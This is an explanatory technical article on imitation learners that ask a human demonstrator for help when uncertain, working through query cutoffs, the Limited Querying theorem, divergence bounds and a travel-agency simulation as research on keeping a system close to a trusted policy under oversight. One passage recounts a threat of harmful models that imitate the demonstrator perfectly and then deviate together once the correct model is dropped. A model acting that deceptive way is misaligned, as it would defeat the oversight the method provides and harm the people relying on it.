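# Choosing query thresholds and query probabilities for imitators that ask when uncertain

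## What an imitator that asks for help does, and which settings must be chosen

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from examples of someone else's actions. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe the task as approximating an expert's policy, a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. The learner normally sees only the action the expert took. For example, it may see a driver turn right at a crossroads without learning that the same driver turns left there one time in five. Below, the demonstrator is the person or other trusted policy whose behaviour the system should copy, and the imitator is the system that acts in the demonstrator's place.

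Many imitators learn from a fixed set of demonstrations and then act alone. This works badly when actions change what comes next, because one odd action can lead to situations that no demonstration covered. Ross and Bagnell (2010) analysed an imitator that errs with probability ε per step in the situations the demonstrator meets. Their worst-case bound on its expected errors over T steps is T²ε, rather than the Tε one might hope for. For a twenty-message exchange and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is 0.4 expected errors rather than 0.02. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, add that much of the world cannot be reset for a second episode. Their example is a sales representative who emails potential clients. Nobody can restart the relationship with a client, and no simulation predicts what clients will want.

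One remedy is to keep the demonstrator available to help. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes robot-gated requests, where the learner decides when it needs help, from human-gated takeover, where a person watches and steps in. A person who watches has to attend to every step, so the saving in human time comes from robot-gated requests. How well these work depends on the learner's rule for asking.

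Suppose an office receives 10,000 messages a month, and software drafts a reply to each. The imitator chooses whether to "send" or "hold" each draft. The demonstrator is an employee who used to make every one of these choices and can now answer 300 queries a month, or 3 percent of the messages. That budget is tight but not absurd. In a toy simulation of a travel agency, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator needed about 487 queries in 32,768 steps, and none of the simulated clients left. Only about three in eight steps called for a decision, so the queries amounted to about 4 percent of real decisions. The imitator also had an advantage, because its list of models included the correct model of the demonstrator from the start.

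### The query loop

Each message takes the imitator through the same steps.

1. The imitator reads the message, together with the history of earlier messages, actions and answers.
2. From its models of the employee, it computes how probable "send" and "hold" would be if she were choosing.
3. It computes a measure of how uncertain those probabilities are.
4. The trigger, the rule that decides whether to query, turns that measure into a decision.
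5. If the trigger stays silent, the imitator picks an action itself. If the trigger fires, the employee picks the action, and the imitator updates its models on her choice.

An imitator has to decide whether to query before it sees the answer. In the protocol of *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), the agent observes the situation, commits to asking or not asking, sees the mentor's action only if it asked, and then acts. This agent may still depart from the mentor's advice, whereas in Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's version, the demonstrator's choice is the action taken when the imitator asks.

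The imitator learns only from the steps on which it queries. If it makes 300 queries a month, it handles the other 9,700 messages without learning what the employee would have done, so it doesn't find out when it was wrong. Its own choices are not evidence of what she would do, and if it treated them as evidence, it would become more confident in whatever it had already guessed.

The bookkeeping is Bayesian, at least in the theory. The imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the employee and a prior, a weight for each model before any data, with the weights summing to 1. The posterior is the same set of weights after her answers:

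posterior(m) ∝ prior(m) × ∏ m(aₖ | hₖ)

Here m(aₖ | hₖ) is the probability that model m gave to her action aₖ after history hₖ, and the product includes only queried steps. For example, two models might each have prior weight 0.5, one in which she sends messages of a certain kind 90 percent of the time and one in which she sends them half the time. If she answers "send", the weights become 0.64 and 0.36. If she then answers "hold" to the next such message, they become 0.26 and 0.74. Whether the correct model is on the list (realizability) and how much prior weight it has, written w, will matter a good deal later.

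Some uncertainty is not worth a query, because the answer would not reduce it. Suppose the imitator gives "send" a probability of 50 percent for two messages, a newsletter and a letter from a lawyer. For the newsletter, every model gives 50 percent, because the employee sends some newsletters and holds others. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from variation in the demonstrator's own choices. No number of queries removes it, and an imitator that sends with the right probability is already copying her perfectly. For the lawyer's letter, half the posterior weight is on models in which she always sends and half on models in which she always holds. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of data about her, and one answer settles it. In the standard decomposition, total entropy is the average entropy within the models plus the information that the action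 would carry about which model is right. Both messages have a total of one bit, which is all in the within-model term for the newsletter and all in the information term for the letter. A trigger based on the total would therefore keep querying about newsletters forever. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, make the same distinction for robots, where aleatoric uncertainty arises when demonstrators solve a task in several valid ways. *Active Imitation Learning from Multiple Non-Deterministic Teachers* (2020) gives an example with two teachers who prefer different but equally good actions, in which a learner that has copied both looks highly uncertain and keeps asking.

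### Two settings with one name

The word "threshold" covers two different things in this literature, and the numbers do not carry over from one to the other.

With a score cutoff c, the imitator computes an uncertainty score u for the message and queries if u > c. If the models are held fixed, it always makes the same decision for the same message.

The model cutoff, α, comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda and applies one stage earlier. It is used to discard models of the demonstrator whose posterior weight is too small relative to that of the models ranked above them. The disagreement among the remaining models then determines the query probability, θ, by a rule given in the next section, so nobody sets θ directly. With α unchanged, θ can be close to 1 in the first days, while many models remain and disagree, and close to 0 some months later.

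Lowering either cutoff tends to produce more queries, which makes the two easier to confuse, but their scales are unrelated. In the travel-agency simulation, α was 10⁻¹⁴, a sensible value given how many models shared the prior weight. A cutoff of 10⁻¹⁴ on an ordinary uncertainty score would send practically every message to the employee.

### What the designer has to settle

The most obvious setting to choose is the level of the cutoff. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, had language models predict recorded human decisions, in areas such as loan approval and content moderation, and then choose between acting and escalating. Each model behaved as if it had a threshold, but the thresholds differed widely, and neither architecture nor size predicted them. An office that only tells a model to ask when unsure is therefore choosing a cutoff without knowing its level.

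The trigger can also be deterministic, random, or a mixture. *ASkDAgger* (2025), an algorithm for robots that learn interactively, always queries when uncertainty exceeds a threshold and queries with a fixed probability when it does not. The random queries collect answers from the whole range of uncertainty. With only a threshold, the imitator would never get answers about messages with low uncertainty, including some it handles wrongly.

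A threshold can stay fixed or change as answers accumulate. It can also change within a single task. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a junior language-model agent updates a belief at every step and hands over to a senior agent when the belief falls below that step's threshold.

The last setting to choose is the source of the uncertainty estimate. An exact posterior over a rich set of models is impractical to compute, so builders use something easier to compute, usually an ensemble of separately trained imitators whose disagreement serves as the score. Alternatives include dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network and measures how much the output changes, and Gaussian-process methods, which measure how far a situation lies from the training data. Keller and colleagues added a Gaussian-process score to a single robot policy and found it competitive with a two-policy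 ensemble and up to about 50 times faster to compute.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved that ensemble disagreement can shrink to zero while real epistemic uncertainty remains, and showed that more data helps only if it comes from the right region. In the paper's central example, unlimited data from one region does not reduce the uncertainty about another, but a single observation from the other region removes it. Likewise, three hundred more answers about newsletters would not reduce the imitator's uncertainty about lawyers' letters. This is a reason to query on the doubtful message itself, provided that the score reflects the doubt.

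### Measuring how far the imitator departs

To say what a given query load buys, one needs a measure of divergence between what the imitator does and what the demonstrator would have done. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, collect the standard definitions. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a finite set of actions it equals ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|, which with only "send" and "hold" is just the difference between the two probabilities of sending. KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence, or relative entropy) is

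KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) )

Its value depends on the order of its arguments, and it is infinite when p gives some probability to an action that has zero probability under q.

Here are three kinds of message on which the imitator is off by the same amount, one percentage point. The logarithms are natural.

| Employee sends with probability | Imitator sends with probability | Total variation | KL(imitator‖employee) | KL(employee‖imitator) |
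|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 0.00001 | 0.01001 | 0.01 | 0.059 | 0.010 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | infinite | 0.010 |

Total variation is the same in every row, but if the bottom row describes replies with another client's file attached, only that row would worry anyone. With 200 such messages in a month, the imitator has an 87 percent chance of sending at least one reply with the wrong file, compared with zero for the employee. In the top row, the same one-point error means about two extra messages out of 200, all of a kind the employee often sends anyway.

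KL(imitator‖employee) distinguishes these rows. KL(employee‖imitator) stays small even in the bottom row, because it averages over the employee's actions, and she never takes the one that causes the trouble. This is a problem because ordinary prediction makes KL(employee‖imitator) small. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out that a Bayesian imitator is guaranteed to do well only in that direction. In a new situation, it has to leave some probability on actions the demonstrator would never take, because it has too little data to rule them out. They recommend bounding the other direction, which rules out anything that is impossible under the trusted policy, and they use an imitator that asks for help to get such a bound.

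A more direct measure is the probability of a particular bad event over the whole run, such as "some client receives another client's file this month". This is the quantity the office cares about, but it is the hardest to bound because it depends on all the steps together and on how people react to what the imitator sends.

### From asking always to never asking

If the trigger fires on every message, the employee makes every choice. All the divergences are then zero, but the query load is 10,000, about 33 times what she can handle. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda note that such an imitator would trivially satisfy their accuracy theorems, so the theorems need an accompanying bound on querying. The zero divergences also depend on an assumption they call fairness: what happens next must depend on the action, not on who chose it. If queried messages wait two days in the employee's queue, clients will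 notice, and events will unfold differently than when she handled every message immediately.

If the trigger never fires, the load is zero and the posterior stays equal to the prior. The imitator then learns nothing more about this particular employee, and the total variation between their distributions over a message can be as high as 1. A good stock of old demonstrations improves the starting point but doesn't guarantee accuracy on messages unlike the old ones.

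The useful settings lie in between. A low average error rate is a reasonable target when mistakes can be corrected, but it is much too weak when a single mistake is irreparable. Suppose the chance of an irreparable error on message t, given none so far, is 1/(100 + t). This chance starts near 1 percent and falls to about 0.01 percent by the end of the month. Its average over the month is under 0.05 percent, and the average approaches zero if the imitator keeps running. But the chance of getting through the month without such an error is 100/10,100, or about 1 percent.

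Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) address this gap in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In their model, each step's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step, and the agent's score is the product of these payoffs, whereas standard theory uses their sum. They require the agent's total chance of catastrophe, beyond the mentor's, to go to zero.

An average can also mislead if it covers only the situations the agent has got itself into. Plaut and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, observe that some definitions of good performance compare the agent with the reference policy only in those situations. By such a measure, an imitator that loses a client over a misdirected file makes no further errors with that client, because the client sends no more messages.

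## How a cutoff on models becomes a query probability

The imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda turns the model cutoff α into a query probability θ by a fixed calculation.

### The algorithm

The imitator repeats these five operations on every step.

1. It computes the posterior weight of every model on its list, using only the demonstrator's answers on queried steps.
2. It ranks the models from heaviest to lightest.
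3. It keeps the nth model in the ranking if that model has at least a share α of the combined weight of the first n:

   weight(mₙ) ≥ α × [weight(m₁) + … + weight(mₙ)]

   The models that pass are the top set.
4. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives to that action.
5. It takes each action with exactly that lowest probability. If the models in the top set disagree, these probabilities sum to less than 1, and the imitator queries with the probability left over:

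   θ = 1 − Σₐ min m(a | h)

   where the minimum runs over the models m in the top set.

For example, if the lowest probabilities are 0.8 for "send" and 0.1 for "hold", the imitator sends 80 percent of such messages, holds 10 percent and passes the remaining 10 percent to the employee.

The rule in step 3 is relative, which matters when many models share the weight. Suppose the list has a thousand models with a weight of 0.001 each, and α is 0.05. A rule that kept only models with a weight of at least 0.05 would keep none. The rule in step 3 keeps the first twenty, because the twentieth has exactly one twentieth of the combined weight of the first twenty, and the twenty-first falls short. In general the top set has at most 1/α members. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), who reuse the rule in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, add that the set always contains the heaviest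 model and that α = 1 leaves only that one. But when all thousand weights are equal, only the imitator's tie-breaking determines which twenty stay, and the correct model has a 2 percent chance of being among them. This is one reason why Cohen, Hutter and Nanda want α to be a few orders of magnitude below w, the prior weight of the correct model.

Step 4 takes the minimum for each action separately, so the minimums for "send" and "hold" can come from different models. With only two actions, θ is the gap between the highest and lowest probability of sending in the top set. Sending the newsletter has a 50 percent probability under every model, so θ is 0 and the imitator never asks about newsletters, however unpredictable the employee is with them. Posterior weight affects only whether a model enters the top set. Within the set, a model with 1 percent of the weight can change θ as much as a model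 with 90 percent.

### Three models of one employee

Suppose the imitator has three models of how the employee treats replies to complaints. Model 1 has a weight of 0.90 and gives "send" a probability of 0.9. Model 2 has a weight of 0.09 and gives it 0.8. Model 3 has a weight of 0.01 and gives it 0.1, so in that model she holds nearly all of these replies for a second look.

| α | Models in the top set | Imitator sends by itself | Imitator holds by itself | θ | Overall chance of sending if model 3 is true | Overall chance of sending if model 1 is true |
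|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 1, 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 0.005 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The last two columns add the probability that the imitator sends by itself to the probability that it asks and the employee sends. With α = 0.05 and model 3 true, the imitator sends by itself with probability 0.8. It passes 10 percent of messages to the employee, who sends one in ten of those, so the total is 0.81. Handling every message herself, she would send with probability 0.1. With α = 0.005, the total is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. An ordinary Bayesian imitator, which averages the three models by weight and never asks, would send with probability 0.883.

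As α falls, θ rises in jumps. Model 2 has 0.09 of the 0.99 that models 1 and 2 hold together, a share of about 0.091. Model 3 has a share of 0.01. So θ is 0 while α is above 0.091, 0.1 from there until α reaches 0.01, and 0.8 after that. Moving α from 0.05 to 0.02 leaves θ unchanged, but moving it from 0.011 to 0.009 multiplies the query rate on complaints by eight. A designer who tunes α in small steps will see the query load stay flat for long stretches and then change suddenly, and the values of α where it changes will shift whenever the weights do.

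Small cutoffs reduce accuracy as well as increasing queries. In the bottom row of the table, if model 1 is true, the employee sends 90 percent of these replies, while the office as a whole now sends 82 percent. When the imitator acts by itself, it sends and holds equally often, although none of the three models assigns the two actions equal probability. If the correct model is in the top set, the minimum rule keeps the imitator from taking any action by itself more often than the demonstrator would. But the rule doesn't ensure that the imitator's unassisted choices occur in the same proportions as hers until the models agree.

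The table describes a single message, but over many messages α also determines how quickly the imitator learns that it is wrong. Suppose model 3 is true and all messages are complaints. With α = 0.5 the imitator never queries, so its weights never change and it keeps sending 90 percent of the replies indefinitely. With α = 0.05 it handles nine messages on average before its first query and sends eight of the replies, whereas the employee would have sent about one.

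Her answers then change the weights. The following table covers the case where she answers "hold" every time. If model 3 is true, the chance of five "hold" answers in a row is 59 percent.

| "Hold" answers so far | Weights of models 1, 2 and 3 | θ with α = 0.05 | θ with α = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900, 0.090, 0.010 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.769, 0.154, 0.077 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.435, 0.174, 0.391 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
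| 3 | 0.101, 0.081, 0.818 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.013, 0.021, 0.966 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.0015, 0.0048, 0.9936 | 0 | 0 |

With α = 0.05, a single "hold" brings model 3 into the top set, and θ rises from 0.1 to 0.8. The imitator with α = 0.005 needs one more answer before it stops asking, but it gets its answers in about 6 messages, compared with about 14 for the imitator with α = 0.05. In that time it sends fewer than one reply by itself on average, while the imitator with α = 0.05 sends more than eight.

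A model can also leave the top set and return. With α = 0.005 and model 3 true, the employee's first answer has a 10 percent chance of being "send". If it is, model 3's weight falls to about 0.001, model 3 leaves the top set, and θ drops from 0.8 to 0.1. If her next answer is "hold", the weight rises to 0.009 and model 3 returns. An α of half the true model's prior weight is evidently too high to keep that model in the top set reliably.

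If model 1 is true instead, as the imitator believes, most of the queries go toward a distinction that hardly matters. The first answer will probably be "send", which removes model 3. Models 1 and 2 remain, and each answer does little to separate them because their probabilities of sending are 0.9 and 0.8. With α = 0.005, the imitator needs roughly 80 answers to remove model 2 from the top set. By then it queries on only one message in ten, so this takes about 800 messages. With α = 0.05, it needs about 20 answers over 200 messages. Small disagreements persist because the imitator seldom asks about them, which also explains the odd exponent in the theorem on queries.

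### The Limited Querying theorem

Let |A| be the number of available actions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that, over an unlimited number of steps,

E[ Σ θₜ³ ] ≤ K, where K = |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

The theorem requires the correct model to be on the list, but it assumes almost nothing else. The environment may change over time and never has to reset, and both the environment and the demonstrator may behave randomly.

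Because the sum of cubes is finite, the query probability θ must tend to zero. For instance, the expected number of steps with θ at least 0.5 is at most 8K, since each adds at least an eighth to the sum. But querying can still continue forever. If θ were 1/√t on step t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6 over all time, but the expected number of queries would be about 200 after ten thousand steps and about 2,000 after a million, and it would keep growing.

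The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the imitator is any good. With α = 0.5, the office's imitator satisfies the theorem with a sum of zero, yet it sends complaint replies that the employee would have held. The paper's other theorems bound the divergence if the correct model stays in the top set.

To see why there are cubes, suppose for now that the imitator could see the demonstrator's action on every step, queried or not. The proof then has four stages.

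- Average the predictions of the n heaviest models, weighted by their posteriors. The squared errors of this average, added up over all actions and all time, have an expected total of at most 6/w + 3.
- Move from averages to single models. The average over n models differs from the average over n − 1 only by the nth model, so if both averages are accurate, the nth model must be accurate too, unless its weight is so small that its errors barely show. A model in the top set has a share of at least α, and its squared errors can therefore total at most α⁻² (24/w + 12).
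- Add up the errors of the whole top set. It has at most 1/α members, which brings the total to α⁻³ (24/w + 12).
- Turn errors into θ. If the truth's probabilities sum to 1, then θ is the sum, over the actions, of the amount by which the minimum falls short of the truth. The square of a sum of |A| numbers is at most |A| times the sum of their squares, and this supplies the factor |A|.

If the imitator saw the demonstrator's action at every step, the result would be a bound on the sum of θ², with the same constant K. But it sees the action only when it queries, which it does with probability θ at a step with disagreement θ. In expectation, such a step therefore counts for θ × θ², or θ³. In the complaints example, each message uses up 0.512 of the allowance K at θ = 0.8 and 0.001 at θ = 0.1. The same allowance therefore permits 64 times as many expected queries at θ = 0.1 as at θ = 0.8.

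### From cubes to a number of queries

An office wants to know how many questions the employee will have to answer, and for that the sum of θ matters, not the sum of θ³. The expected number of queries in T steps is the expected sum of θ over those steps. Since the average of a set of non-negative numbers is never more than the cube root of the average of their cubes (a case of Jensen's inequality),

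E[queries in T steps] = T × (average θ) ≤ T × (K/T)^(1/3) = T^(2/3) K^(1/3)

The constant is K^(1/3) = α⁻¹ |A|^(1/3) (24/w + 12)^(1/3), so halving α doubles the bound on the number of queries. When the number of messages grows eightfold, the bound grows fourfold, so the maximum query rate per message halves.

The constant K is so large that the bound is not useful here. For complaints, with two actions, α = 0.005 and model 3 true, so that w = 0.01, K is about 3.9 × 10¹⁰ and its cube root is about 3,400. For 10,000 messages the theorem gives a limit of about 1.6 million queries, so it doesn't rule out a query on every message. It does so only once the number of messages, T, exceeds K, which would take an office with 10,000 messages a month about 320,000 years. But in the run of "hold" answers above, the imitator stopped asking after five.

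The theorem shows that queries must become rarer, and roughly how, but it can't be used to plan a query budget. If the designer keeps α at a fixed fraction of w, K grows as the fourth power of 1/w. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call this dependence disappointing and their route to the proof circuitous, and they do not know whether a better rate is possible. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the 2021 post that announced the paper, they already expected that the bounds could be much tighter.

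Part of the dependence on w looks hard to avoid in the worst case. A prediction that averages over all models has a total error that grows with log(1/w), but one that relies on the single heaviest model can have a total error that grows with 1/w. In the discussion under that post, Cohen explains the difference with an example in which N models start with more weight than the truth and each makes exactly one wrong prediction, each at a different time. The predictor that relies on the heaviest model then follows each of them in turn and errs N times. A further argument in the same discussion is that real demonstrators will not produce such a sequence, at least early on. If a typical answer contradicts half of the remaining models, twenty answers rule out a million. The office could therefore have the imitator query on every message for a few weeks and then treat the posterior as its new prior,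 a remedy the paper also proposes informally. The truth should by then have a far larger weight, unless most of the models behave alike for those weeks and differ only later. That exception is awkward because a model that copies the employee in all routine business but departs from her in a rare, important case is just the sort one would like to catch.

### The travel-agency simulation

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda ran their algorithm once, on a toy task published with the theorems in 2022. The demonstrator handles client relations at a travel agency for wealthy, demanding clients. When one of three clients needs a restaurant, she tells a colleague whether it should have plenty of vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and a room that photographs well. For each client and each of these four features, she says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. These twelve probabilities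 describe her completely, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible demonstrators, and the imitator has a model of each.

In the paper, the three clients make a request on any given step with probability 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64. On steps without a request, there is nothing to do and every model predicts this, so θ is 0. A client leaves if the recommendations received so far are more than 100 times more likely under some other set of four probabilities than under the right one. For example, a client who always wants a Michelin star leaves after one recommendation of a restaurant without one.

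With α = 10⁻¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ steps per run, the imitator made 486.75 ± 52.63 queries per run over 20 random seeds, and no client left during any run.

One run at step 1,000 shows how cautious such a small α makes the imitator. The second client always wants a star and a photogenic room, wants vegetarian dishes two times in three and wants local specialities one time in three. The demonstrator therefore asks for a restaurant with a star and a photogenic room, but neither of the other two features, with probability 2/9, or 0.222. The imitator does so by itself with probability only 0.111, because the top set still contains a model that is wrong about local specialities. The odds against that model are already about four million to one, but α = 10⁻¹⁴ keeps any model until the odds against it reach a hundred trillion to one.

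A rough calculation gives a number of queries close to the 487 in the experiment. If a rival model gives one feature a probability of 2/3 when the true probability is 1/3, each answer either halves or doubles the rival's odds. It halves them two times in three, so three answers produce one net halving on average. A cutoff of 10⁻¹⁴ corresponds to about 46.5 halvings, or about 140 answers. Three clients therefore need about 420 answers, and somewhat more in practice because the questions about a client continue until the slowest of the four features reaches the cutoff.

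By the same count, halving α would require about three more answers per client, or nine per run, whereas the theorem's bound on expected queries would double. The query load in this task grows with the logarithm of 1/α because there are few models and any two differ visibly, so each answer has a good chance of counting against the wrong ones. As α shrinks, the load would climb faster on a list with many models nearly identical to the true one, like models 1 and 2 in the office, and fastest with Cohen's queue.

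The experiment is weak evidence for anything beyond the mechanism. The correct model was on the list, the clients' tastes never changed, and the stream of requests did not depend on what the imitator did. The paper reports only one value of α. No client was lost in twenty runs, but at the usual 95 percent confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as 14 percent of runs.

### Varying α, and finding the top set at all

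Bengio and colleagues later varied α in a related task, with a guardrail instead of an imitator. Their agent repeatedly picks one of ten slot-machine arms, for at most 25 steps. A reward above a certain level makes the machine explode and ends the episode. There are 1,024 candidate models of the rewards. The guardrail forms the top set by the same rule as the imitator, but it uses the highest probability of an explosion over the set, whereas the imitator uses the lowest probability of an action. The guardrail blocks any arm whose highest explosion probability exceeds a limit.

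Over 10,000 episodes, the guardrail with α close to 1 blocked little, and the machine exploded often. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. Middling values did about as well as a guardrail that simply averages over the posterior, and sometimes led to both more explosions and less reward.

They also found that, with a large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk on arms with a true explosion probability of 0.5. Across all arms, its estimate was still at or above the true risk far more often than the theory guarantees, because it did better on the less dangerous arms. An office that judged its α by the imitator's record on all messages together could likewise overlook poor results on the riskiest messages.

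In both experiments the full posterior was small enough to compute, but for an imitator built from large neural networks it is too large. Bengio and colleagues warn that the top set is much harder to approximate than the posterior. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues call it an open question how to approximate this kind of imitation tractably. They write that an ensemble might stand in for the top set, but they are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant modes of the posterior, meaning every distinct kind of model that still has non-negligible weight. In the complaints example, if the office trained five networks and each amounted to an independent draw from the posterior, there would be a 95 percent chance that none of them resembled model 3. The imitator would then behave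 as if α were 0.05 or higher, whatever value the designer had chosen.

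## Choosing the cutoff from the divergence one will accept

An office that could compute the posterior exactly would still have to choose α. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove one theorem on how likely the correct model of the demonstrator is to stay in the top set, and three that bound the divergence while it remains there. A designer can use the four theorems together to work out the benefit of a smaller α.

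### Keeping the correct model in the top set

The correct model stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight.

The proof tracks the inverse of the correct model's posterior weight. This number starts at 1/w and changes with every answer, but its expected value never rises. If model 3, with a weight of 0.01, is true in the complaints example, the inverse weight starts at 100. The employee answers "hold" with probability 0.9, which lowers it to 13, and "send" with probability 0.1, which raises it to 883. The expected value is still 0.9 × 13 + 0.1 × 883 = 100.

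A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected value never rises. If it is also never negative, the chance that it ever reaches a given level is at most its starting value divided by that level. The correct model can leave the top set only if its weight falls to α or lower, which means its inverse weight reaches 1/α or higher. The inverse weight starts at 1/w, so the chance of this is at most (1/w)/(1/α), or α/w.

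With α = 0.005 and w = 0.01, the theorem's limit is 50 percent. Model 3 had a 10 percent chance of dropping out at the first answer, well below that limit.

The guarantee covers the imitator's whole lifetime, so the office accepts the risk α/w once rather than every month. It also holds when harmful models predict correctly for a long time before deviating. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, one commenter imagined a group of harmful models that copy the demonstrator perfectly until the correct model is no longer among those the imitator consults, and then all deviate together. Cohen replied that this never happens if α is low enough. While the harmful models make the same predictions as the correct one, each answer multiplies all of their weights by the same factor, so the harmful models' weights don't grow relative to the correct model's.

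### The factor 1 + θ

Suppose the correct model is in the top set. For an action a, let d(a) be the probability that the demonstrator would take it and i(a) the probability that the imitator takes it unassisted. Since i(a) is the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives to a, and the correct model is one of them, i(a) can't exceed d(a). With probability θ the imitator asks, and then the demonstrator takes a with probability d(a). The overall probability of the action is therefore

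i(a) + θ d(a) ≤ (1 + θ) d(a)

If the correct model is in the top set, no action becomes more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator. This factor is at most 2. The complaints example reaches the limit when α = 0.005 and model 1 is true. There θ is 0.8, and the office as a whole holds 18 percent of the replies, 1.8 times the 10 percent that the employee would hold. The limit fails if the correct model is outside the top set. With α = 0.05 and model 3 true, "send" becomes 8.1 times as likely, although θ is only 0.1.

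The shortfalls d(a) − i(a) add up to exactly θ, so the theorem on limited querying also gives a bound on accuracy. If the correct model stays in the top set, the expected sum over all time of the cubed distance between the imitator's unassisted probabilities and the demonstrator's is at most K/(1 − α/w), where K is again the constant |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12). Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say that only this result justifies calling their system an imitator, since earlier theory gave little reason to think that imitators could exist in environments that never reset.

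If we include the demonstrator's own answers, the total variation distance on a single step is at most θ(1 − θ). The distance is small when θ is near 0, because the models agree, and when θ is near 1, because the demonstrator makes nearly every choice. The bound is largest at θ = 0.5, where it equals 0.25.

### From single steps to whole runs

The probability of a whole history is the product of the probabilities of the actions and of the environment's responses to them. Dividing the history's probability under the imitator by its probability under the demonstrator cancels the response probabilities, so the ratio is at most the product of the factors 1 + θ.

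That cancellation is why the fairness condition is needed. The condition covers the demonstrator as well as the environment, so her choices must not depend on which earlier steps the imitator queried. The employee might violate this if, after months of seeing only difficult messages, she grows suspicious of everything that reaches her and holds a letter she would once have sent. A commenter under the 2021 post added that a person taking an action is never quite the same physical event as a machine taking it, and an attacker could exploit the difference. The theorems on querying, the top set and convergence don't require fairness, but the two below do.

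If θ is 0.1 on each of a hundred messages, the factors multiply to about 14,000, and if it is 0.01 on each of a thousand, they multiply to about 21,000. So an imitator that is nearly right on every message can still, in the worst case, make some month-long sequence of events thousands of times more likely than it was under the employee.

**KL divergence.** Let M = t^(2/3) K^(1/3). This is the limit on the expected number of queries in t steps. The KL theorem compares the distributions over everything that happens in those steps, given that the correct model stays in the top set:

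KL(imitator‖demonstrator) ≤ M/(1 − α/w)² − log(1 − α/w)

For small α/w this is practically M. The same number appears in both places because a step with query probability θ adds at most θ to the divergence, and the sum of θ over the run is the expected number of queries. This gives the office a more useful estimate than the theorem does. If the office expects 300 queries in a month and α/w is small, the month's divergence is at most about 300 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), whatever K is. Even this estimate is pessimistic, because a single step can't add more than about 0.14 nats, and a step with θ = 1 adds none.

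Because t^(2/3) grows more slowly than t, the divergence per step tends to zero. The total divergence may keep growing, and Cohen confirmed in the discussion that his bound on the total never gets close to zero, however much data there is.

**Unlikely events.** Let p be the probability of some bad event in the first t steps if the demonstrator makes every choice. Let q be the probability that the event happens under the imitator while the correct model stays in the top set. The published theorem bounds q by a long fraction with logarithms of logarithms. An inequality in its proof is slightly stronger and much easier to use:

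p ≥ q × exp(−M / q^(1/3))

To guarantee that q is at most 1 percent, the designer needs a demonstrator whose p is below the right-hand side at q = 0.01. That limit is about 10⁻⁴ for M = 1, 7 × 10⁻²³ for M = 10, and about 10⁻²⁰³ for M = 100. The theorem gives no information about q unless p is below e^(−M).

The requirement is so severe because the theorem on querying limits the sum of θ³ only on average over all runs. A rare event might consist of exactly the runs in which querying goes on unusually long. In runs that make up a fraction q of the total, the average sum can be as high as K/q. The proof has to allow for this, so a more careful demonstrator improves the guarantee only a little. Squaring an already tiny p, say from 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, divides the guaranteed q by eight at most.

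### A procedure for setting α

The theorems lead to a recipe.

1. Choose f, the tolerated probability that the correct model ever leaves the top set.
2. Estimate w, the prior weight of the correct model, and err on the low side.
3. Set α = f × w.
4. Compute K, and from it M, the limit on expected queries over the period of interest.
5. For each bad event that matters, find the smallest q that the inequality above guarantees, and add f.

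Putting α = f × w into the formula for K gives

K = |A| f⁻³ w⁻³ (24/w + 12) ≈ 24 |A| / (f³ w⁴)

K grows roughly as the fourth power of 1/w, because three factors of 1/w come from α and one comes from the errors of the heaviest models. Halving w multiplies K by about 16 and the limit on expected queries, which depends on the cube root of K, by about 2.5. Halving f multiplies K by 8 and the limit by 2.

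Because of the addition in step 5, the provable bound on the risk of any bad event can't fall below α/w, however careful the demonstrator is. The theorems don't limit the risk after the correct model has dropped out of the top set. If the employee would send a client's file to a stranger with probability one in a billion, an office that chose f = 1 percent still can't prove that the imitator's risk of doing so is below 1 percent. The true risk may be far lower, because the imitator won't necessarily cause harm when the correct model is missing from the top set.

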